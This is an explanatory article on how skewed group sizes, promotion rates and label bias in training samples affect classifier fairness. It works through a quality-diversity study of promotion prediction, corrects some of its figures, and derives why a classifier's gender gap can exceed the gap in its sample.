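# How skewed group sizes and promotion rates in training data affect the fairness of classifiers

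## How a skewed training sample is made and how its effects are measured

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as "promote" and "do not promote". It learns from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. If men were promoted more often than women in those cases, the trained classifier will usually favour men too. This is hard to study with real personnel records, because nobody knows how much of the gap between men and women reflects merit, how much reflects past discrimination, and how much depends on which records the firm kept. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions treat different groups, therefore often take an existing data set, skew its make-up by a known amount, train a classifier on the result and measure what the classifier does.

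*Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization* (Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius, 2024) uses a public dataset of 54,808 employees to predict who will be promoted. Each record contains features such as department, education, training, performance and tenure, along with a label for whether the firm promoted the person. "Promoted" is the positive label, meaning the favourable outcome. Gender is a protected attribute, and women are the protected group, which is the group a fairness study checks for unfavourable treatment. A classifier can still infer gender after the gender column is deleted, because other features can reveal it. These features are called proxies, or "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016).

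### What an experimenter can change

A training sample can be skewed in three ways. The first is to change the group share, the fraction of the sample that belongs to a group, so that women make up, for example, a tenth of the records instead of half. The second is to change each group's positive rate, the share of its members who have the positive label. Both are done by selecting which records to include, without altering any of them. The third is to edit the labels, for instance by marking a promoted woman as not promoted.

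Studies differ in which properties of the sample they change. In one experiment, *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* varies only the group share, by drawing at random within each group until the groups reach the desired proportions (stratified random sampling). Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, varied either the group share or the overall positive rate across fifteen values from 1% to 99% and held the other at 50%. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) varies the association between group and label. It codes both as 0 or 1 and, without altering any records, draws training sets in which the two codes match for 0% to 100% of people, in steps of 10 percentage points. At 100%, everyone in one group has the positive label and nobody in the other does.

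### Drawing from four cells

The procedure for setting group shares and positive rates together is short.

1. Split the records into four cells: promoted men, unpromoted men, promoted women and unpromoted women.
2. Fix how many people the sample should contain from each group, and what positive rate each group should have.
3. Multiply the two to get the number of promoted people each group needs. The rest of the group comes from its unpromoted cell.
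4. Draw the required number at random from each cell and pool the four draws.

One of the samples that Jaramillo and colleagues built has 2,192 men with a positive rate of 65% and 2,192 women with a rate of 35%. Since 2,192 × 0.65 is 1,424.8 and 2,192 × 0.35 is 767.2, the four draws must come out at roughly these sizes:

| | Promoted | Not promoted | Total | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,425 | 767 | 2,192 | 65% |
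| Women | 767 | 1,425 | 2,192 | 35% |
| Both | 2,192 | 2,192 | 4,384 | 50% |

Because the draw within each cell is random, the promoted women in the sample resemble those in the full file in training, tenure and performance scores, apart from chance differences. Only their number relative to the other cells changes. An experimenter who picked the weakest promoted women would change the group's features as well as its positive rate, and could not tell which change had affected the classifier.

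The size of a sample of this kind is limited by whichever cell runs out first. If the dataset has N people in a cell that must make up a fraction w of the sample, the sample can have at most N/w people, so the smallest N/w across the cells is the limit. Adult, for example, is a widely used dataset of 48,842 US census records in which the positive label is an income above $50,000. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that women make up about 32% of Adult and that 11.36% of them have the positive label, which comes to about 1,775 women. In a sample with the proportions of the table above, 17.5% of the people are women with the positive label, so a sample drawn from Adult could have at most about 10,100 people. With positive rates of 50% in both groups, the limit would be about 7,100, and either way more than three quarters of the dataset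 would go unused.

Each additional attribute splits the cells further. Jaramillo and colleagues also controlled age in their promotion samples, so they had eight cells to fill. Their Adult sample with equal numbers and equal positive rates by both gender and race contains only 1,680 people. Copying records from the scarce cell allows a larger sample but gives the classifier no new people to learn from. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) treats the choice between discarding and duplicating records as a separate setting, alongside the group proportions and the label distribution within each group.

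Sample size can also confuse a comparison, because a classifier trained on fewer people tends to be less accurate whatever the skew. Brzezinski and colleagues avoided this by fixing every subset at 1,100 people. With women at 10% and half the labels positive, for example, they drew 55 low-earning women, 55 high-earning women, 495 low-earning men and 495 high-earning men. The promotion samples of Jaramillo and colleagues range from 4,384 to 6,576 people, so a small difference in accuracy between two of them may not come from the skew.

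### Missing people and false labels

The four-cell draw is a form of selection bias. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) uses that term for data in which the sample of individuals misrepresents the underlying population. Label bias can look identical in a summary table, but the paper uses that term for training data in which a person's label differs from the one they would have in an undistorted record.

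Suppose a sample starts with 2,192 women, of whom the firm promoted half, or 1,096. To bring their positive rate down to 35%, an experimenter can relabel 329 promoted women as not promoted. Ceccon and colleagues describe such an edit by a flip factor,

f = Pr(y′ = negative | y = positive, s = d),

where y is the original label, y′ the label after the edit, and s = d picks out the disadvantaged group. Here f is 329/1,096, or 0.30. Alternatively, the experimenter can take 329 promoted women out and put 329 unpromoted women from the wider file in their place. Either way the sample has 2,192 women and a positive rate of 35%. After the relabelling, however, 329 women with the features of promoted employees carry a false label. After the exchange every label is still correct, and the sample misleads only about how common promotion is among women.

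Removing promoted women without replacing them takes more deletions, because the group shrinks as its promoted members leave. Lowering the women's positive rate to 35% takes 506 removals and leaves 590 promoted women among 1,686. If the sample also contained 2,192 men, these removals would reduce the women's share of the sample from 50% to 43% as well. If the men also started from a positive rate of 50% and 506 unpromoted men were deleted, the groups would be equal in size again, with positive rates of 65% for men and 35% for women. Legast and colleagues call this paired removal "malicious selection", after someone who picks cases to make one group look worse.

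Random removal, by contrast, shrinks a group's share of the data but leaves its positive rate roughly unchanged. Dropping 80% of the women without regard to their labels leaves 438, which lowers their group share to 17% but keeps their promotion rate near 50%. Ceccon and colleagues study this kind of underrepresentation, and Legast and colleagues include it as one of their subtypes of selection bias. To describe a training set adequately, it is therefore not enough to say that a group is underrepresented without saying whether the removal depended on the label.

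Label bias has variants too. Ceccon and colleagues flip a set proportion of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, whereas Legast and colleagues start from a numerical score, such as an exam grade, and lower it before applying the pass mark:

biased score = S − β × A × scale + noise.

S is the original score, A is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, β sets the strength of the bias, and scale is half the distance between the highest and lowest scores. With grades from 0 to 20, a β of 0.1 lowers the score of each member of the disadvantaged group by one point. Without noise, a student in that group on the pass mark of 10 would then fail, while one with 15 would still pass. The false labels are therefore concentrated among borderline cases, whereas a proportional flip would have spread them across strong and weak candidates.

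"Correct" and "false" here are relative to the original file. The firm may have passed over deserving women before its records were resampled, and a random sample of those records would reflect any such decisions.

### Measuring the gap

A confusion table sets a classifier's predictions against the labels. Fairness measures need one table per group. Suppose a classifier judges 100 men and 100 women whose positive rates are again 65% and 35%:

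| | Predicted promoted | Predicted not promoted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, promoted | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Men, not promoted | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| Women, promoted | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Women, not promoted | 13 | 52 | 65 |

The predicted positive rate is the share of a group to which the classifier gives the favourable outcome. It is 66% for men (52 + 14) and 41% for women (28 + 13). The true positive rate is the share of promoted people to whom the classifier gives that outcome, which is 80% for both men (52/65) and women (28/35). The false positive rate is the share of unpromoted people to whom the classifier gives it, which is 40% for men (14/35) and 20% for women (13/65).

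| Measure | What it requires | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal predicted positive rates | Ratio 41/66 = 0.62; difference 25 points |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Difference 0 |
| Equalized odds | Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | Differences 0 and 20 points |
| Four-fifths rule | A selection rate of at least 80% of the highest group's rate | 0.62, below 0.8 |

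So the same predictions satisfy equal opportunity and fail the other three. The classifier correctly predicts promotion for the same share of promoted women and promoted men, but it wrongly predicts promotion for unpromoted men at twice the rate it does for unpromoted women. Legast and colleagues measure equalized odds as the larger of its two gaps, which is 20 points here.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity a poor definition of fairness. A firm could satisfy demographic parity by promoting well-qualified men and randomly chosen women at the same rate. A perfect classifier, meanwhile, fails it whenever the groups' positive rates differ. With the 200 people above, such a classifier would favour 65% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of 0.54, and would miss demographic parity by a wider margin than the flawed one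 does. It would meet equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. The weakness of these two criteria is that they depend on the labels. If the labels record unfair past decisions by the firm, a classifier that repeats those decisions meets both criteria.

A gap between groups can look small as a difference but large as a ratio. Predicted positive rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 5 points, yet their ratio is 0.5. Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences, which stay between −1 and 1 and cause fewer problems with division by zero. Papers also vary in which group's rate they subtract, which changes the sign. Ceccon and colleagues subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's, so the earlier example scores +0.25 on demographic parity. Legast and colleagues subtract the other way round and would report −0.25.

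Under the four-fifths rule in the regulations of the EEOC (2024), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. For example, if a firm promotes five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6, but promoting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The rule's legal standing is now in doubt because OPM, the US government's personnel office, has removed references to the underlying guidelines from its own regulations, though fairness researchers still use the 0.8 threshold. Jaramillo and colleagues extend it to a "fair zone" from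 0.8 to 1.25 (1/0.8), so a classifier can also fail by favouring women too much.

### Which people the classifier is tested on

All of these figures depend on the test set, the people on whom the researcher scores the trained classifier. The test set can have the same skew as the training data, or it can be unskewed, keeping the make-up of the original file. Suppose the firm had promoted half of its men and half of its women, and the 65% and 35% came from a four-cell draw. Random draws within cells leave the true and false positive rates unchanged, apart from chance. On an unskewed test set, the classifier from the example would then favour 60% of men (half of 80% plus half of 40%) and 50% of women (half of 80% plus half of 20%). The ratio is 0.83, so the same classifier that failed the four-fifths rule on skewed test data would now pass it.

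False labels in the test set, by contrast, distort only the measures that use labels. Suppose we take 100 women from the unskewed test set, 50 of them promoted, and randomly relabel 15 of the promoted women as unpromoted. The classifier still favours 50 of the 100, so demographic parity is unchanged. But it favours about 12 of the relabelled women, who now count as false positives, so the women's apparent false positive rate rises from 20% to 34%. When Legast and colleagues scored models on biased and unbiased versions of their test data, they also found that label bias distorted the measures that use labels but not demographic parity, while selection bias distorted every measure they tried.

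An unskewed test set retains any unfairness in the original data. In the original Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women have the positive label. Ceccon and colleagues accept this and call a test set "unbiased" only in the sense that it is a simple random sample of the original data. Legast and colleagues instead start from student records in which the two genders pass at nearly the same rate, and assume that those records describe a fair world.

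Jaramillo and colleagues compute accuracy and the ratio of predicted positive rates on the whole skewed sample, which they also use to train their networks. On that sample, a network that reproduces the gap between the 65% and 35% promotion rates scores as more accurate, and one that predicts promotion equally often for men and women must misclassify some of them. The results describe how a classifier would treat a workforce with the promotion rates the experimenters chose, and it may treat the firm's actual employees very differently.

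## The promotion experiment: six samples with set group sizes and promotion rates

Jaramillo and colleagues built their skewed samples to test a method that produces many neural networks from one sample, sorts them by how they treat each group, and lets the user choose between them. Ordinary training produces a single classifier, so a firm that uses it never learns whether a slightly less accurate one would have treated men and women much more evenly. Standard remedies for bias do not always help. In a comparison of 17 of them that the study cites, fairness improved in about 46% of cases and got worse in 25%, while accuracy fell significantly in 66%.

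The study first appeared in November 2024. Jaramillo and colleagues published it the next year in *Applications of Evolutionary Computation*, the refereed proceedings of a conference in Trieste, edited by García-Sánchez (2025). A revised version has tidier tables and the same results.

### The promotion records

The data probably come from a programming contest that Singh describes in *WNS Hackathon Solutions by Top Finishers*. WNS, a business process management company, supplied 54,808 training records for the September 2018 contest, the same number as the promotion file contains. In the contest's scenario, a firm nominates employees based on past performance, trains them, and then decides whom to promote. If managers passed over deserving women at the nomination stage, those women are missing from the file. Singh calls the problem "based on a real-life business use case", which leaves open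 whether the records describe real employees.

Responsible AI Toolbox's *Cohort Case Study 3*, a tutorial for a fairness software library, uses a file of the same size and lists its twelve features: department, region, education, gender, recruitment channel, number of trainings, age, the previous year's rating, length of service, whether the employee met more than 80% of performance targets, awards, and average training score. Jaramillo and colleagues also list gender and age among the features and do not report removing either, so their networks could probably use both directly, without proxies.

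Only 8.5% of the employees in the file, about 4,670 people, were promoted. About half the people in each sample were promoted, so the samples include a large share of the file's promoted employees and a small share of the unpromoted ones. For example, the sample with equal promotion rates contains 2,864 promoted employees, about 61% of those in the file, and 2,864 unpromoted employees, about 6% of those in the file.

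This also changes what an accuracy figure means. On the full file, a program that predicted promotion for nobody would be right 91.5% of the time. *Optimizing employee promotion predictions using machine learning* (Benabou and Touhami, 2026) reports an accuracy of 96.21% on 54,808 employee records for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 65% to 69% that the networks of Jaramillo and colleagues reach on the promotion samples, where predicting promotion for nobody would be right 50% of the time or less.

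### The six samples

Jaramillo and colleagues drew four samples from the promotion file and two from the Adult census data.

| Sample | People | Men | Women | Men's positive rate | Women's positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 5,728 | 2,864 | 2,864 | 50% | 50% |
| Men favoured | 4,384 | 2,192 | 2,192 | 65% | 35% |
| Men favoured and doubled | 6,576 | 4,384 | 2,192 | 67% | 35% or 33% |
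| Gender and age crossed | 4,508 | 2,254 | 2,254 | 50% | 50% |
| Adult, equal rates | 1,680 | 840 | 840 | 50% | 50% |
| Adult, stratified | 13,565 | 9,224 | 4,341 | 31% | 11% |

Each sample has a second protected attribute. In the promotion samples it is age, split at 34 years, and half of each sample is young and half old. The promotion rate differs by age only in the crossed sample. In the Adult samples the second attribute is race, recorded as white or other. The stratified Adult sample keeps roughly the proportions of the original census file, including positive rates of 26% for white people and 16% for everyone else, so it is the only one of the six without an artificial skew.

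For the sample with twice as many men, one table lists a positive rate of 35% for women and another lists 33%. Either rate is consistent with the stated overall rate of 56%.

In the crossed sample, men, women, young people and old people all have a positive rate of 50%, so the sample looks balanced if one checks gender alone or age alone. The skew appears only in combinations of the two, where the rates are 67% and 33%. The descriptions conflict about which combinations have the higher rate. In the 2024 version, Jaramillo and colleagues print a table in which older men and younger women have the 67% rate, but the caption lists younger men and older women as the advantaged groups. The revised text agrees with the caption. Another passage in the 2024 version gives the higher rate to younger men and younger women, which is impossible if young and old people are promoted equally often.

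### How the search finds its networks

A neural network predicts an outcome from a person's features through layers of weighted sums, and the weights determine the prediction. Jaramillo and colleagues first chose the layout of their networks by conventional cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a network on part of the data and scores it on the rest. The promotion networks have two hidden layers of 35 and 15 nodes, and the Adult networks have layers of 64 and 32.

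Developers usually train such a network by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. Jaramillo and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which tries altered weights and keeps the ones that do well. This search is less efficient, but it can work with any score and yields a collection of networks.

The search is a version of MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced to find the best solution at each point of a user-defined space. Here the space is a two-dimensional map. One axis is the women's predicted positive rate divided by the men's, and the other is the same ratio for young and old people, or for white people and others in the Adult dataset. Each axis runs from 0 to 2 in 30 steps, which gives 900 cells, each about 0.067 wide.

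1. Alter the weights of networks found earlier to produce a new network.
2. Run the new network on every person in the sample, and compute its accuracy and its two ratios.
3. Use the two ratios to find the network's cell on the map.
4. If the cell is empty, store the network there. If the cell already holds one, keep the more accurate of the two.
5. Repeat.

*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes the original method as altering solutions by mutation, which randomly changes one solution, and cross-over, which mixes several. Jaramillo and colleagues used CMA-ME, a faster variant that Fontaine, Togelius and colleagues introduced in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019). CMA-ME tracks which combinations of changes have recently worked well and mostly tries similar ones next.

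The search compares networks only within a cell, so a network that heavily favours men cannot displace one that treats both groups alike, even if it is more accurate. The final map shows the best accuracy the search found for each pair of ratios.

For each sample, Jaramillo and colleagues report two networks. The "best model" has the highest accuracy anywhere on the map. The "best fair" model has the highest accuracy inside the fair zone, where both ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.25. That zone covers about 5% of the map. They also measure how far each network is from equal treatment, which is the point where both ratios are 1:

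distance = √((gender ratio − 1)² + (second ratio − 1)²).

### What the networks did

The label ratio in the next table is the women's positive rate in the sample divided by the men's. The other ratios use predicted positive rates.

| Sample | Label ratio | Best model's ratio | Best model's accuracy | Best fair model's ratio | Best fair model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1.00 | 1.27 | 65.5% | 0.84 | 64.4% |
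| Men favoured | 0.54 | 0.24 | 68.8% | 0.83 | 64.8% |
| Men favoured and doubled | 0.49–0.52 | 0.26 | 68.9% | 0.82 | 64.6% |
| Gender and age crossed | 1.00 | 0.82 | 66.6% | 0.93 | 65.9% |
| Adult, equal rates | 1.00 | 0.93 | 84.5% | 0.93 | 84.5% |
| Adult, stratified | 0.35 | 0.34 | 84.8% | 0.80 | 83.3% |

The largest change is in the sample that favours men. Women were promoted about half as often as men, but the most accurate network predicted promotion for them only about a quarter as often. Jaramillo and colleagues report this ratio, 0.24, but not the two rates behind it. If the network predicted promotion for half the sample overall, the rates would be about 81% for men and 19% for women, compared with 65% and 35% in the labels. The gap can widen like this when a classifier has little useful information besides group membership, as the next section explains.

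In the stratified Adult sample, by contrast, the gap hardly widened. The ratio was 0.355 in the labels and 0.344 in the best network's predictions. For race, the gap even narrowed. White people had the positive label about 1.6 times as often as others, and the network predicted it for them 1.5 times as often.

Jaramillo and colleagues conclude that in skewed samples the most accurate networks are concentrated in the part of the map that matches the data. This fits the Adult result, where the label ratio and the best network's ratio fall in the same column. The men-favoured sample fits poorly, because its best network is five columns from the label ratio, on the side that is worse for women.

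Much fairer networks were nearly as accurate. In the men-favoured sample, the women's ratio rose from 0.24 with the best model to 0.83 with the best fair one, while accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points, or about 176 more errors among 4,384 people. In the stratified Adult sample, the ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.80 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

Reaching the fair zone reduced accuracy less in Adult, even though its label ratio was lower. A perfect classifier helps explain this. To reach a ratio of 0.8 in the men-favoured sample, it would have to raise the women's predicted positive rate from 35% to 52% (0.8 × the men's 65%). Women are half the sample, so it would misclassify 8.5% of the sample. In Adult, it would have to raise the women's rate from 11% to about 25%, but women are only 32% of that sample, so it would misclassify about 4.4%. Real networks lose less accuracy than this, partly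 because they can change their predictions for people about whom they were unsure and often wrong.

The equal-rate promotion sample most clearly shows that models with similar accuracy can treat groups differently. Its most accurate model predicted promotion for women 1.27 times as often as for men, just outside the fair zone. The most accurate model within the fair zone predicted promotion for women 0.84 times as often as for men. The two differed in accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, or about 61 people out of 5,728. A firm that looked only at accuracy would have picked the model that favours women, but a slightly different run of the search might have led it to pick one that favours men.

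Equal promotion rates in the sample did not prevent either result. The four-cell draw equalises the labels but not the other features. If women had, for instance, higher training scores or worked in departments with more promotions, a network could favour them more often even though they were promoted at the same rate as men, and this could account for the 1.27. Chance could also account for it, because the search is partly random and Jaramillo and colleagues give one result per sample, with no measure of how much repeated runs would differ.

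In the crossed sample, the best model, a network, fell outside the fair zone because of age. It gave the favourable outcome to young people 1.36 times as often as to old people, although both groups had a promotion rate of 50%. The best fair network reduced this ratio to 1.06 and made only about 32 more errors among 4,508 people.

### Doubling the number of men

Doubling the number of men raised the best network's ratio only from 0.24 to 0.26, so both networks fall in the same column of the map. Entering the fair zone also required a similar drop, of 4.3 points instead of 4.0.

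This is weak evidence that group share does not matter, because several other things changed. The men's positive rate rose from 65% to 67%, the women's may have fallen from 35% to 33%, the overall promotion rate rose from 50% to 56%, and the sample grew by half. Some of these changes could have offset each other. When more of the people in a sample are promoted, a classifier does better by predicting promotion more often, which tends to bring the groups' rates closer together. At the extreme, a classifier that favours everyone has a ratio of 1. A lower label ratio has the opposite effect.

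No experimenter could have avoided this problem entirely. If men and women have different positive rates, adding men moves the overall rate towards the men's. With rates of 65% and 35% and twice as many men as women, the overall rate is 55%. Keeping it at 50% would mean lowering both groups' rates, for instance to 60% and 30%, which would change the label ratio from 0.54 to 0.50. Separating the effect of group share from the others therefore takes several samples, including one with equal numbers of men and women at the same 67% and 33%. Jaramillo and colleagues had no such sample because they aimed to test the map.

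### How far the results can be trusted

The search scored and selected its networks on the same people, with no separate test set, skewed or unskewed. A network can therefore score well partly by fitting the peculiarities of those people. The risk is greatest in the equal-rate Adult sample, which has 1,680 people. With 55 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 nodes, and a single output, a network has about 5,700 weights, more than three per person. Its accuracy of 84.5% is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new people.

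The fairness ratios have the same weakness. Jaramillo and colleagues state that their method found a model that meets the four-fifths rule in every case, but four of the six best fair models have gender ratios between 0.80 and 0.84, close to the lower limit. The model for the stratified Adult sample has a ratio of 0.8014. If it predicted the favourable outcome for about a fifth of the women, chance would typically move its ratio by about 0.03 in a new sample of the same size, so it would fail the rule almost as often as it passed. A user who wanted a dependable margin would need to choose a network further inside the zone and check it on new people.

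A classifier in the fair zone can also be unfair to combinations of groups. In the crossed sample, a rule could promote everyone in the two combinations with a 67% promotion rate and nobody in the other two. It would promote half the men, half the women, half the young and half the old, so both its ratios would be exactly 1, the fairest possible result by the map's standard. But if the two promoted combinations were older men and younger women, the rule would never promote a younger man or an older woman, however good their record.

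That rule would also be right about 67% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the best fair network and 66.6% for the best network overall. A network with access to gender and age could have learned it, but the search did not find it. The 0.7-point gap between the two networks therefore comes from an imperfect search and is not evidence that fairness and accuracy conflict in this sample.

One of the study's headline figures is also wrong. Jaramillo and colleagues write that moving from the best model to the best fair model reduced accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points and the average distance from equal treatment by 30%. The accuracy figure is right, but by their own tables the average distance fell from 0.526 to 0.180, or 66%. Someone probably misread as a percentage the result for the first five samples, in which the distance fell by an average of 0.30 units on the map. The reported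 correlation of 0.915 between the accuracy lost and the improvement in distance also leaves out the stratified Adult sample. With all six samples it is 0.79.

Even the corrected average needs careful interpretation, because the distance depends on which group's rate is the numerator. If a network gives women a favourable prediction a quarter as often as men, the ratio is 0.25 and the distance is at least 0.75. With the groups reversed, the ratio is 4, which is beyond the edge of the map, and the distance is at least 3. The fair zone is the same whichever group's rate is the numerator, because its limits, 0.8 and 1.25, are inverses of each other.

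The main limitation of the 0.24 ratio is that the promotion networks were weak. In the men-favoured sample, a rule that promoted every man and no woman would be right 65% of the time. The best network had the employees' ratings, training scores and awards, yet it was less than four percentage points more accurate than that rule, and the best fair network was slightly less accurate than the rule.

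Jaramillo and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional method could do slightly better, but the tutorial from Responsible AI Toolbox suggests that the difference is large. The tutorial trains LightGBM, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, on 38,365 of the promotion records and tests it on the other 16,443. The published scores imply that the program correctly classified about 83% of the promoted employees and 78% of the unpromoted ones. Its accuracy would therefore be about 81% on a sample in which half the people are promoted, some 15 percentage points above the best network for the equal-rate sample. The program did about equally well for men and women.

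Part of that difference may come from the much larger training set. The networks may also have received less information. Jaramillo and colleagues list 14 features for the promotion data and report that they turned each categorical feature into a set of yes/no columns. The file has nine departments and at least ten regions, which alone would take more than 14 columns, so either the figure refers to the features before this conversion or the networks did not receive all the data. The evolutionary search is unlikely to be the main cause, because the conventionally trained baseline network reached only 66.3%. A classifier that made better use of the employees' records would have gained less from relying on gender, and might have widened the gap much less.

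## Why the classifier's gap can exceed the gap in the sample

Suppose that employees' records held no useful information about who deserved promotion. In a sample where the firm promoted 65% of men and 35% of women, the best available estimate would be a 65% chance for every man and a 35% chance for every woman. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome would then predict promotion for all the men and none of the women. Its probabilities would match the sample exactly, but its yes-or-no predictions would lower the ratio of women's promotion rate to men's from 0.54 to zero. The promotion networks of Jaramillo and colleagues had a little more useful information, and their ratio fell to 0.24.

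### How sampling moves the cutoff

Let q(x) be the true probability, meaning the chance that a person with features x has the positive label before any skewing. The odds are q(x) divided by 1 − q(x), so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5. Bayes' rule splits a person's odds of promotion into two factors:

odds = (how common x is among the group's promoted members ÷ how common x is among its unpromoted members) × the group's overall odds of promotion.

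The four-cell draw picks people at random within each cell, so it leaves the first factor alone and changes only the second. It therefore multiplies the odds of every member of a group by the same number. If a is the group's true odds divided by its odds in the sample, that number is 1/a, and the probability a classifier should learn from the sample is

q′(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + a(1 − q(x))).

Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove this formula in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* and show that it preserves order within a group. If one woman had a better chance than another before the sampling, she still has a better chance afterwards.

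To be right as often as possible, a classifier gives the favourable outcome when q′(x) is at least one half. By the formula, this happens when q(x) is at least a(1 − q(x)), or equivalently when

q(x) ≥ a / (1 + a).

A cutoff of one half on the skewed probability is therefore a different cutoff on the true one. Suppose the firm had promoted half of its men and half of its women, and an experimenter then moved the rates to 65% and 35%:

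| | True odds | Sample odds | a | Cutoff on the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 1.86 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Women | 1 | 0.54 | 1.86 | 0.65 |

If a man and a woman have identical records and a true probability of promotion of 0.6, the sampling changes his probability to 0.74 and hers to 0.45. The classifier therefore predicts promotion for him but not for her. The same happens to every such pair with a true probability between 0.35 and 0.65.

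The actual promotion file started from a much lower rate, 8.5%. If that rate held for both men and women, a network trained on the sample that favours men would recommend people whose chance of promotion exceeded a cutoff of about 5% for men and 15% for women.

The formula holds only if selection depended on group and label alone. Removing women at random changes neither factor, so a is 1 and the cutoff stays at one half.

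### A worked example with two bell curves

How far the gap widens depends on how many people have a true probability between the two cutoffs. The following example is a fresh calculation, not a published result, and it makes four assumptions:

- Each employee has a single score, which follows one bell curve among promoted people and another, of equal width, among unpromoted people.
- Men and women have the same two curves, and half of each group was promoted before the sampling.
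- The sampling moves the promotion rates to 65% for men and 35% for women, with equal numbers of each.
- The classifier knows each person's gender and has learned the probabilities exactly.

Let D be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Before the sampling, the score alone gives an accuracy of Φ(D/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 65% corresponds to a D of 0.77, and 85% to a D of 2.07. The true odds at a score s, measured from the midpoint between the curves, are e^(D × s). Cutoffs on the true probability of 0.35 for men and 0.65 for women therefore lie at scores of −0.619/D and +0.619/D, respectively.

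At 65% accuracy, the cutoffs are −0.80 for men and +0.80 for women. 88% of promoted men and 66% of unpromoted men score above the men's cutoff, while 34% of promoted women and 12% of unpromoted women score above the women's. The predicted positive rate in the skewed sample is therefore 0.65 × 88% + 0.35 × 66%, or about 81%, for men and 0.35 × 34% + 0.65 × 12%, or about 19%, for women.

| Accuracy from the score alone | Men's predicted positive rate | Women's predicted positive rate | Ratio, skewed sample | Accuracy, skewed sample | Ratio, unskewed test set |
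|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless score) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 65% | 0 |
| 65% | 81% | 19% | 0.24 | 69% | 0.29 |
| 81% | 68% | 32% | 0.46 | 82% | 0.68 |
| 85% | 67% | 33% | 0.49 | 86% | 0.76 |
| 100% (perfect score) | 65% | 35% | 0.54 | 100% | 1.00 |

With the weak score, 54% of people in the unskewed population have a true probability between 0.35 and 0.65, so gender decides the prediction for more than half of the population. With the 85% score, only 14% of people are in that range. With a perfect score, nobody is in that range, and the classifier reproduces the label ratio.

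The 65% row is very close to the results for the men-favoured promotion sample, where the best network had a ratio of 0.24 and an accuracy of 68.8%. Starting from 65% is reasonable because the best network for the equal-rate sample reached 65.5%. Using 65.5% instead would give a ratio of 0.25 and an accuracy of just under 70%.

Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the networks used many features instead of one score, and the search evaluated them on the same people it had used to select them. Men and women may also have differed before the sampling, since the best network for the equal-rate sample favoured women by a ratio of 1.27, where the example would give 1. For the sample with twice as many men, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.19 to 0.23, depending on which of the two published promotion rates for women is correct, while the actual ratio was 0.26. The example explains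 why the gap widened so much, but it can't predict the ratio to two decimal places.

The 81% row shows that better predictions might have raised the ratio from 0.24 to 0.46. The LightGBM program in the software tutorial would have reached about 81% accuracy on a balanced sample.

Using gender raises accuracy in the skewed sample from 65% to 69%, but it lowers accuracy to 61% on an unskewed test set, where gender is unrelated to promotion. A developer who tested only on skewed data would see an improvement.

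### Feature strength in other experiments

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derive a formula for the same setting without the two groups. If a share p of people have a label, the most accurate classifier exceeds that share by

1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p)) / D.

When p is 0.65 and D is 0.77, the excess is 15.5 points, which again gives 81% for the men. The excess grows quickly as the features become less predictive. When three quarters of people have the label and the curves are half a standard deviation apart, the classifier assigns the label to nearly everyone.

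Leino and colleagues also measured the excess on four real data sets. In one on diabetes, 66% of people had the more common label and the excess was 8 points, compared with 8.8 from the formula. In one on drug use, 78% had the more common label, the features were weaker, and the excess was 12 points, compared with 16.5 from the formula. Real features do not follow bell curves exactly, so the formula only approximates the size of the effect.

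This part of the excess is unavoidable for a classifier optimized only for accuracy, but Leino and colleagues found another part that can be prevented. Gradient descent gives weak features too much weight when training data are scarce. If more of the weak features point towards one label than the other, the classifier predicts that label too often, even when both are equally common. In their simulations, the excess shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 cases. Removing the overweighted features also reduced it without reducing accuracy.

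Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested a similar prediction with images, where they could control both the groups and the skew. They randomly divided the classes of each image set into positive and negative, then inverted a share ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones. The inverted and unaltered images formed the two groups. With an ε of 0.15, 65% of the unaltered images and 35% of the inverted ones are positive, the same rates as in the promotion sample. They repeated each experiment with 20 random divisions of the classes, and tested the networks on images with the same skew as the training data.

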